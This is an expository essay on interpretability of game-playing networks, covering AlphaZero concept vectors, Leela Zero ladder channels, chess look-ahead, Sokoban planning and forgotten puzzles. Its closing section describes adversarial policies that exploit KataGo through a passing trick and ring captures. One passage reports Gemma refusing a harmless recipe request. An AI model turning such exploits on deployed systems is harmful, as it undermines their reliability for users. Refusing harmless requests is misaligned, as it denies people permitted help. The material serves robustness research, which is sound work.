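A layer with three activations illustrates the effect. Suppose that AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, and that after each of the first three moves the activations in the better line minus those in the worse line are (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 1) and (3, 0, 0). We want a vector of weights that makes the weighted sum of the activations higher in the better line every time. We require a difference of at least 1, because a vector of zeros would satisfy "at least as high". The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) meet this requirement, with differences of 1, 1 and 1.2 and an L1 norm of 1. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give differences of 1, 1 and 1.5, and their L1 norm is only 0.5, the smallest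 possible. Minimising ordinary length instead gives roughly (0.48, 0.05, 0.10), which is slightly shorter but uses all three activations.

A static concept is one that is present or absent in a single position, such as "this ladder works." To find it, a researcher would collect positions with the pattern and require the weighted sum to be high in each, much as with a probe. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check that their method recovered ideas people had labelled.

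The new ideas they were after are dynamic, meaning that they motivate a plan over several moves. Here AlphaZero's search supplies the constraints. From a starting position, the search produces the line it likes best and others that it tried and rejected. The vector must satisfy

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

for every move t, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a rejected one. In Go, the preferred line might chase a group up a working ladder, while the rejected line gives atari from the wrong side. When the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with poorer ones that branch off after one move, two moves and so on, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by luck.

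Many vectors still satisfy the inequalities. One of the layers used has 16,384 activations, and a few dozen inequalities hardly restrict a vector with that many entries. Finding such a vector is therefore no evidence that the network has a concept, and the vector may describe only the position it came from. Most of the evidence for a concept has to come from the filters.

### Filtering for teachable and new ideas

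The first filter uses another network as a pupil. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same constraints held. They chose as the pupil the latest version from earlier in AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

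A weak student network will improve with almost any training from a strong teacher, so the researchers trained other copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those copies improved significantly less. However, students trained on one concept's positions also did better on random positions than students trained on random ones, so some of the benefit must come from the concept's positions being good teaching material in general. The students trained on the concept also learned faster on new examples of it than those trained on random positions, but this does not show how much of the gain came from the concept itself.

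The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each group of activations. They then approximated each concept vector as closely as possible using k directions from one set, and again using k from the other. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. At these rates, about 175 of every 10,000 vectors would pass both filters.

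They had some reason to expect new ideas in the layers they searched. In one layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games, although the raw boards from human games were, if anything, slightly more varied. But the novelty score compares kinds of position as AlphaZero's network represents them. A vector can pass the novelty test because the positions it describes rarely arise in human games, even if a grandmaster would know exactly what to do in them.

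### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on four top chess players, all current or former world title holders. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they worked on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

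| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 out of 52. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

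Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Scores fell by at least one puzzle on two concepts and didn't change on three, and the total gain was eleven, so the thirteen results vary enough to imply a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. That is still unlikely to be chance, but it is a much weaker result, and it comes from only four people.

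It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may simply start looking for surprising moves, though they think this is less likely with players who search for such moves all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped test this explanation.

The puzzles themselves are impressive. In one of them, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, lets Black attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour weakens the position of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would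 lose. Much like the stone at Q15 in the Go ladder, the pawn determines whether a plan that otherwise looks identical works.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but they admit that it is not clear exactly what unites the examples. Their description would fit much good chess, so as a label for this vector it would have very low recall. One grandmaster's score on the puzzles for this concept nevertheless rose from zero to two out of four. He may have picked up a pattern that nobody in the study could put into words, or two of the later puzzles may have suited him better.

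### Familiar words and fighting liberties

When a pattern does resemble something people know, using the familiar name for it can mislead. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in Leela Zero that rises with the number of liberties a group has, and calls it a liberty counter. One expert Go player has argued that a network more probably tracks "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group.

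A group's number of fighting liberties can differ from its number of liberties. For example, a group might have two empty points next to it. One is an eye, a point the group surrounds, which the opponent can fill only as the capturing move. The other is an outside point, where an opposing stone would be in atari unless the opponent first played a connecting move. The group has two liberties, but capturing it takes three moves: the connection, the outside point and the eye. The number of fighting liberties can also depend on the purpose. The same group might have four in a race against one neighbour and six against another, and with some repeated captures the number can't be a whole number.

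A feature that gave the value 3 for this group would be wrong as a count of literal liberties but right about what matters in the game. The fault may lie in the labels, as with OthelloGPT's discs, which linear probes could read only as "mine" and "yours". But the name can also lead people to expect too much of the network. If Leela Zero counted liberties, it should notice when a group has only one left, yet users have found positions where it fails to do so for very large groups. This suggests that it uses a collection of approximations that usually work.

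To choose between the two names, a researcher would need groups whose literal and fighting counts differ. In ordinary ladders, the two counts are the same at every step because the fleeing group has no eyes and the attacker needs no preparatory moves.

### Feature, heuristic, algorithm, concept

Papers on game-playing networks use these four words loosely, though each stands for a different claim. For example, Schut and colleagues call a vector a "concept" if it passes their tests, without implying that the network can use it the way a person uses an idea. The table defines each word more strictly and lists the evidence that would justify using it.

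| Word | Evidence that justifies it | Example with ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A direction that recurs across positions, more than in an untrained network | Something is active in many ladders, whatever it stands for |
| Heuristic | The network uses it, and it gives the right answer in most cases but fails in some that one can describe | A rule that works for short ladders and ignores distant stones |
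| Algorithm | A sequence of steps found inside the network that leads to the right answer for every case in a stated range | Activations that follow the chase, or check its path, for any length and direction |
| Concept | The pattern stays the same across cases, combines with others and is absent where it should be | The network also finds the one stone that breaks two ladders |

A feature doesn't need a name, but naming it adds the claim that the label fits. The evidence for that claim is the label's precision and recall on positions that researchers didn't use to choose it. The OthelloGPT neuron that responds to A4, B4 and C4 is a good example of a heuristic, because researchers know both what it does and when later layers have to correct it.

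The term "algorithm" needs the most care, since correct answers alone cannot show which procedure produced them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams who analysed the same network on the same mathematical task and reached contradictory mechanisms, although each looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be about the network itself and not the procedure around it, to refer to things that exist inside the network, to trace a causal chain step by step, and to make predictions that could turn out false. The claim "Leela Zero reads out ladders" would fail the first requirement if the reading happened in the search rather than in the network.

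They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch. Roughly, an explanation E should be at a peak of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated it is, so that no small change to E improves the balance. This is useful for labels, because anyone can rescue a label by adding exceptions. Suppose a researcher adds "except near the edge" to the rule for a ladder feature, and writing down the exception takes 20 bits. If the amended rule predicts the feature's activity so much better that it saves 500 bits, the edge probably matters to the network. If it saves 5, the researcher is patching a bad label.

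A system can have an algorithm without having a concept. KataGo's ladder routine is an algorithm, but it can't relate its result to anything else on the board. Conversely, a network could judge ladders by a mixture of heuristics and still combine those judgments flexibly enough to meet something like the generality constraint. People who play Go well without ever reading a ladder perfectly probably do the same.

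### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words for each other's ideas. As a warning, they cite the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017, which kept its name because its activity matched human ratings of sentiment fairly well. The name sentimentₘ, with the m for "machine", would have reminded people that the neuron's activity probably differed from sentiment in ways still to be discovered. By the same convention, a feature in a Go network that is active in many ladders could be called ladderₘ until someone has tested it on broken ladders.

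Hewitt and colleagues think the most useful words are neither too specific nor too general. A word for a single arrangement in full detail would hardly ever be needed, and a word that applied to everything wouldn't distinguish anything. Useful words also combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "ladder" does in the Go term "ladder breaker". Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to describe a pattern at length with existing words, but they argue that people can't think or talk efficiently if they have to repeat a long description every time.

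They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word, goodₘ, to its vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the word. To capture what Gemma treats as a good answer, they had it score its own answers and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely goodₘ", but when asked for one that was "extremely not goodₘ", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The training had never paired the word with "not". Gemma had often given its lowest scores to refusals. The average scores, 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, were not far apart, but the new word did combine with others, and it revealed a preference that the English word "good" would have hidden.

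A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), reports that models asked to explain such words sometimes gave what it calls machine-only synonyms, which look unrelated to people but have the same effect on the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a new word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. When people asked it for "a lack answer", its answers did become much shorter. So a word can reliably control a model and still give people the wrong idea of what it means.

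Leela Zero takes no words as input, so nobody can ask it for a ladderₘ move, and a new word for one of its patterns would only be useful among people. Lin and colleagues use a notation instead of new words. They write "Opp.Queen ← OwnQueen" for a feature that is active on the enemy queen because of the player's own queen, so readers can see from the label what to test. The notation suits simple relations between pieces, but a plan like the one with the bishop and the h6 pawn would need a very long formula. A new word might help with such patterns if players can recognise what it refers to. To check this, one could teach the word to several strong players with examples, as Schut and colleagues taught their concepts, and then ask each player separately which of a hundred new positions it applies to. If their answers match each other but not the network's activations, the players have learned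 a different pattern from the network's.

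## Testing whether the network acts on the pattern

A feature can be labeled accurately and still have no effect on which move the network chooses. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activations that seem to represent the pattern, leave the board as it is, and see whether the policy changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching compares two positions that differ in one detail, such as the ladder at E4 with and without the white stone at Q15.

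1. Run the network on the position without the stone and save its activations.
2. Run it on the position with the stone and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the first position again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activations with those from the second. Let the later layers compute from there as usual.
4. Record the change in the log-odds of starting the ladder, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that move.
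5. Repeat for every other place of interest.

We can use log-odds to compare moves that start from different probabilities. For example, a fall of 1.88 in log-odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 98% to 88%.

The imaginary network with three activations shows what the procedure finds. Its activations were (4, 7, 2) for a long ladder that works and (2, 7, 1) for a long ladder that is broken, and the weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) gave a read-out r of 4.0 and 2.0. Suppose the network's last step gives the ladder move log-odds of 2r − 6. Copying activations from the broken ladder into the working one then has these effects:

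| Activation copied | Activations afterwards | Log-odds | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 7, 2) | 2.0 | 88% |
| First | (2, 7, 2) | −0.4 | 40% |
| Second | (4, 7, 2) | 2.0 | 88% |
| Third | (4, 7, 1) | 0.4 | 60% |
| All three | (2, 7, 1) | −2.0 | 12% |

The first activation accounts for 60% of the fall and the third for 40%. In a real network the shares need not add up to 100%, because the later layers do more than add activations together. Patching the second activation has no effect, but its value is 7 in both positions, so this pair could not have revealed any role it plays. Patching can only find what differs between the two runs, so much of the skill is in choosing the pair.

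Ablation removes information instead of swapping it, usually by setting activations to zero or to their average. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the probability of the working long ladder to 6%. In the working short ladder, (0, 1, 5), that activation is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A component can therefore matter a lot in some positions and not at all in others. A large effect may only mean that the network is malfunctioning, since the later layers may never receive a zero there in normal play. If the effect is small, another part of the network may hold a copy of the information.

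Steering adds a direction to the activations. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the broken ladder's (2, 7, 1) gives (3.2, 7, 2.6), which raises r to 4.0, and the network now starts a ladder that fails. This shows that the later layers respond to the direction as expected from its label, but not that the network normally puts the information there itself. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output somehow, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size.

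### One early channel in Leela Zero

Researchers studying ladders in Leela Zero's largest network in 2023 generated 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, Black was chasing and had the move, and the boards differed only in that one had a white stone further along the ladder's path. Without that stone, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With it, the probability was 3.4%. The network ran without search, so it distinguished the two kinds of board on its own.

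The researchers then copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 256 numbers that the network holds for each crossing, taken across the whole board. They scored each patch by

(patched − working) / (broken − working)

where each term is the average log-probability of the ladder move. A score of 0% means that the patch did nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the working ladder exactly like a broken one.

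Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks replaces 1,805 numbers and scored 79.9%. By the scores above, this lowers the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel in those blocks scored 15.7%. Information travels only two lines per block, so in the example the researchers worked through, a breaker could not affect the ladder move before about the fourth block. The network's assessment of the ladder therefore formed about as early as its design allows.

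Channel 118 seems to register a white stone in a certain part of the board, whether or not anyone is being chased towards it, so "breaker indicator" is a better name for it than "ladder detector". It can look like the ladder direction that a probe is meant to find, but when the researchers moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely and channel 118 hardly changed. Some other part of the network must detect the ladder and combine that with the presence of the white stone, but the study did not find it.

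Most of the rest of the mechanism also remains unexplained. The researchers found 154 combinations of block and channel that feed channel 118, but patching through those alone scored only 31.5%. Beyond the first blocks, the influence on the move spreads over much of the network, and a few late layers have the opposite effect. The patches also ran in only one direction, so they show that a change in channel 118 is enough to suppress a good ladder move, but not whether the network needs the channel to avoid a bad one. Testing that would require holding the channel at its "no breaker" values while the rest of the network processes a board with a breaker.

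These results cover only ladders running from the top right to the bottom left. Follow-up work suggested that each of the other three directions has its own early channel with the same function. Leela Zero is about equally good at all four, so its performance doesn't reveal that it learned each direction separately. The experiments also used only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, possibly because players rarely play ladders out. Leela Zero does act on information about ladder breakers, but its method resembles the patchwork that Freeborn expects more than a single rule about liberties.

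### Look-ahead in a chess network

Nothing about channel 118 suggests that Leela Zero follows the chase move by move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something closer to reading ahead. They tested whether a chess network represents moves it would play later, and whether its choice of the present move depends on those representations. They used a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero without search. The network scores a move from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

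Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning line. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker network could solve, since simple pattern recognition may be enough to solve them, and kept the roughly 22,500 others that Leela solved. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

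Patching required a second position to pair with each puzzle. A program tried many small random changes to the board and chose one that greatly altered Leela's preference but barely affected the weaker network's. Changes that affect only the stronger network are more likely to involve look-ahead.

If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's later move, and h4 is a natural place to look. Jenner and colleagues found that patching the third move's landing square at the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the last layers.

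Something therefore has to carry information from h4 to g6. In a transformer, attention heads do this. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that control how much every square draws from every other. One head in the twelfth layer often had a large weight linking the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

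Other heads connect squares in the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, except back to the square it came from. This kept information about the move itself but removed information about what the rook would do on arrival. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, such blocking lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

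Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. After the twelfth layer, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. This would be the weakest evidence on its own, but the interventions had already shown that the network uses the activations on the third move's landing square.

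A sceptic could say that Leela has only learned what certain sacrifices look like, and that h4 matters because it is part of that pattern. The rook-head experiment makes this less plausible, because it blocked the consequences of a rook being on a square that no rook had yet reached. But the puzzles favour such patterns. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

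### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers know more about how look-ahead works in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. These networks learn by trial and error, without search and without being given a model of how moves change the board. They process each position several times before moving.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. In levels with a short and a long route for one box, they then used the probes' directions to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. Steering the last layer this way made the agent solve the level by the long route 81% of the time, compared with 4% for random directions of similar size. The agent's plans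 also came closer to what it eventually did when it had extra time before its first move.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that a similar network stores its plan in particular channels, which they call path channels. Each is active on squares where the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction. Ablating the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Part of that gap comes from ablating more channels, but ablating only 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Probes had given the path channels some weight, but also gave weight to others that merely correlate with the plan. Changing the path channels for the agent's own movement redirected the agent in 53.2% of attempts, while pushing the network's activity along the probe's direction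 did so in only 20.7%.

The network forms its plan through the weights between path channels, which extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 level. That change would have been hard to choose without knowing what the weights do.

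*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported an unsuccessful search for a representation of how good each plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels partly fill this role, since stronger paths suppress weaker ones, but they found no sign that the channels represent a path's length. The network favours short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first. By exploiting this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes. Its training penalised every step, which is a reason to favour short routes, but the path channels do not represent that reason. This is very close to what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale, and it occurs in one of the clearest cases of planning found in a game-playing network.

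### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, re-examined the chess network that Jenner and colleagues had studied to see what happens when it gets a puzzle wrong. They used the logit lens, a method that removes whatever the layers after a chosen point would add and computes a policy from what remains. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

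Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only those in which the network, once given the correct first move, assigned more than 50% probability to each of its own later moves in the solution. The network could therefore finish the combinations in the forgotten puzzles, although it did not play the first move itself. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

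A correct move might rank first in one of fifteen layers by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same attention weight again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the move's remaining probability depended on look-ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. Probes of an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference is that these moves are harder to predict.

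The look-ahead was working, so later computation must have overridden it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer. The solutions are mostly aggressive, with about 87% involving a sacrifice and 77% beginning with a check, but in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They measured this with Stockfish's evaluation terms, calculating how much the moves favoured at each layer would improve, for example, the safety of the player's own king. The early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, and the late layers safer ones.

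To test the explanation, the researchers calculated which change in the activations would make the policy give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change at layer 13, just before the override. With the best setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes did much worse.

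This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers solutions the network already has. With a push half as long as a typical activation vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a network that takes more risks will find some solutions it had never computed. Sandmann and colleagues could not say precisely how the network implements the preference.

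The last layer makes the network fail the forgotten puzzles, but it greatly improves play overall, so it is not a mistake that training should have removed. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the full network reached an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of 2268, while the policy from the second-to-last layer reached 1670. That is the difference between a strong club player and an ordinary one.

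### Answers that do not reach the move

Dennett's phrase describes success without understanding. Forgotten puzzles suggest that understanding without success is also possible, since the network works out a winning line and then plays something else. Similarly, a chess player can calculate a sacrifice correctly, distrust it, and castle instead. We wouldn't conclude from this that she had failed to understand the sacrifice.

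The comparison depends on what the network has worked out, because it could represent a line of moves without representing that the line wins. A network that ranks a forced mate below a quiet move seems to be missing that fact. The mating move often ranks first until the last step, which is some evidence that the network has detected the win. But that earlier ranking exists only because researchers applied the final policy computation to activations from before the last step, where the network itself never ranks moves. It is safer to say that the network computes most of what a correct decision requires but does not make that decision.

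Even this weaker claim is a problem for the internal-model standard. Queloz and Beckmann argued that people look for an internal model because it predicts success in new cases. In forgotten puzzles, the network has the model but still fails, so finding a mechanism shows what a network can compute but not how often the result decides its move. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead might have predicted that the network would never miss a mate in two. The standard also requires the model to influence the move, and here it does, by keeping the correct move at 5.8% instead of 1.0%. It would be better to ask how often that influence decides the move.

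A network can also play below its ability because it has been set to imitate a weaker player. Maia-3 is a chess transformer that imitates people, and one of its inputs is the rating of the player it should imitate. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied that rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, and ablated each of the 128 attention heads at every setting. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network. Their average depth shifted by 0.88 of a layer out of eight for knight moves that attack king and queen at once, and by about half a layer for similar attacks by other pieces. One head in an early layer contributed roughly the same amount at every rating, while the contribution of two deeper heads grew to about 30% of the total for knights.

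Mates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, and even blunders depended on deeper heads, so the higher setting does not necessarily make the network look further ahead. The result comes mainly from one size of network, but it shows that the same weights can find a move by different means at different settings, and that poor play at 700 is not evidence that the weights lack what better play requires.

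Success without grasp is easier to find, since search can supply it.

### Does adding search change the verdict?

For forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's value output after the correct move with its value output after the move it preferred. The correct move led to the better value in 97.0% of the puzzles. The network cannot make this comparison in a single run, because each position needs its own run, but search makes it by running the network on each position. With enough search, the engine solved the forgotten puzzles, though it needed more search than it would have with a policy from the layer before last.

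When run on these puzzles, the search used in training spent an average of 93.1% of its tries on the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the solution if such positions had come up in training. The most likely reason it did not is that these positions are too rare, and that a preference for safety that helps in ordinary games carries over to them.

Search is less reliable with ladders. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the amateur Go player xela gave seven versions of Leela Zero 2,000 tries each at a position where White can start a ladder that a distant black stone breaks.

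| Version | Blocks | Policy for the losing ladder move | Tries spent on it | Plays it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | No |

Versions 57 and 91 are competent here even though their networks lack an adequate grasp of the ladder. Their policies favour the losing move, but the search reads the ladder out and rejects it. Version 45 also avoids the losing move, but this isn't evidence that it took the breaker into account. It also failed to start the ladder in a second position where the ladder works, because its search kept giving atari from the wrong side. The 40-block version gave the ladder move 97% in that second position and 3% in this one, which suggests that its network can tell them apart without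 search. But stones in several corners differ between the two positions, so this comparison is much looser than those between pairs that differed by a single breaker.

The middle versions failed because their networks were good enough to misdirect the search. Version 116's policy assigned a probability of only 6% to Black's escape from the ladder, so the search tried it 34 times. It followed the chase part of the way, but the value output put White's chances of winning at 79%, and the search switched to other moves before reaching the breaker. With a weaker network that favored particular moves less strongly, the search would have continued along the chase.

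Another player in the same discussion found a more extreme case with a later version. Black had broken a ladder with a distant stone, and the program favored a reply near that stone that left the ladder broken. Only three of its 1.3 million tries tested whether Black could now escape. When the player played the escaping move himself, the program's estimate of White's winning chances started falling after 2,000 tries.

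The search follows the exact rules of Go, so in one sense the full program always has a correct model of how ladders work. Programmers supplied that model, much as they supply KataGo with its ladder results, and it helps only in the lines of play that the network selects. The number of tries, as well as the network, affects how often the search reaches the ladder breaker. Two people who ran the same version of Leela Zero for different lengths of time could therefore reach different verdicts about it and both be right.

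## Changing the position or the rules

A network that has learned a rule for ladders will choose the same moves as one that has learned only a good habit, as long as the habit works in the positions they are given. A researcher can tell them apart by keeping the principle fixed and changing the features that usually accompany it until the rule and the habit lead to different moves.

Suppose a Go network has learned not to start a ladder whenever the opponent has a stone in the corner the ladder runs towards. This habit works in most games because a stone there is often in the way. To test for it, a researcher can have the network play Black and put a white stone in that corner, just off the ladder's path. The ladder still works, so Black should start the chase, but a network with this habit would not. She can also leave the corner empty and put a white stone in the ladder's path in the middle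 of the board, where a network with this habit would start a chase that fails. A network that gets both kinds of position right does not have this habit, although it may have a more reliable one.

### What to settle beforehand

A researcher who chooses her changes after seeing the results can make almost any network pass or fail. She first has to say which system she is testing, with how much search, and what it is supposed to understand, and then set a standard for fair changes. The correct answer must still follow from the principle, and she must be able to check it, as she can by reading out a ladder. The network's input must be able to express the change, which rules out testing Leela Zero on a new way of capturing stones. The change also shouldn't make the task harder for an unrelated reason.

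Ideally, the changed position should also be one that could arise in play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) criticise a test by Lan and others for not meeting this condition. In that test, adding two moves chosen to cause trouble made KataGo play badly when it used fewer than 50 search steps per move, although the moves hardly changed the winning chances it estimated with 800 steps. But KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and these implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The test may therefore have measured its reaction to an impossible move history.

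The score that counts as failure depends on what the rival explanations predict. If a network gets 95% of ordinary ladders right, and the rule and the habit disagree in all 200 test positions, a network with the rule should score about 95% and one with only the habit close to zero. A score of 50% could mean that the network follows the rule in half of the positions and the habit in the other half, but it would not mean that the network is guessing. The researcher might decide in advance to count any score below 80% as a failure, since with 200 positions chance moves a score near 80% by about three percentage points.

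She also needs to know how people do on the same positions, because some changes make a task harder for everyone. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, where they call a Go program human robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. A human-robust program can still lose to a brilliant move, but it cannot miss something that an amateur would see.

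### KataGo and the ring

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues set out to beat it. They froze a copy and trained a second program, the adversary, to win against it. They used AlphaZero's training method with two changes. The adversary trained only on its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and first played early, weak versions of KataGo.

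A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing while some of the adversary's hopeless stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, this meant KataGo got no points for that territory. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but many Go players would dismiss it as a quibble about scoring. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

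The next adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's own. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. The rules of Go treat a ring like any other group.

| KataGo's tries per move | Early passing forbidden | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
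| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 tries per move. Ten million tries take more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still wins most games.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it did not become a good Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary's search wrongly assumed that Wang would reply like KataGo.

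For most of a game that KataGo loses, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often falls only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changes slowly and is less confident. KataGo's high estimate would be reasonable in the games it trained on, where a player in such a position nearly always wins.

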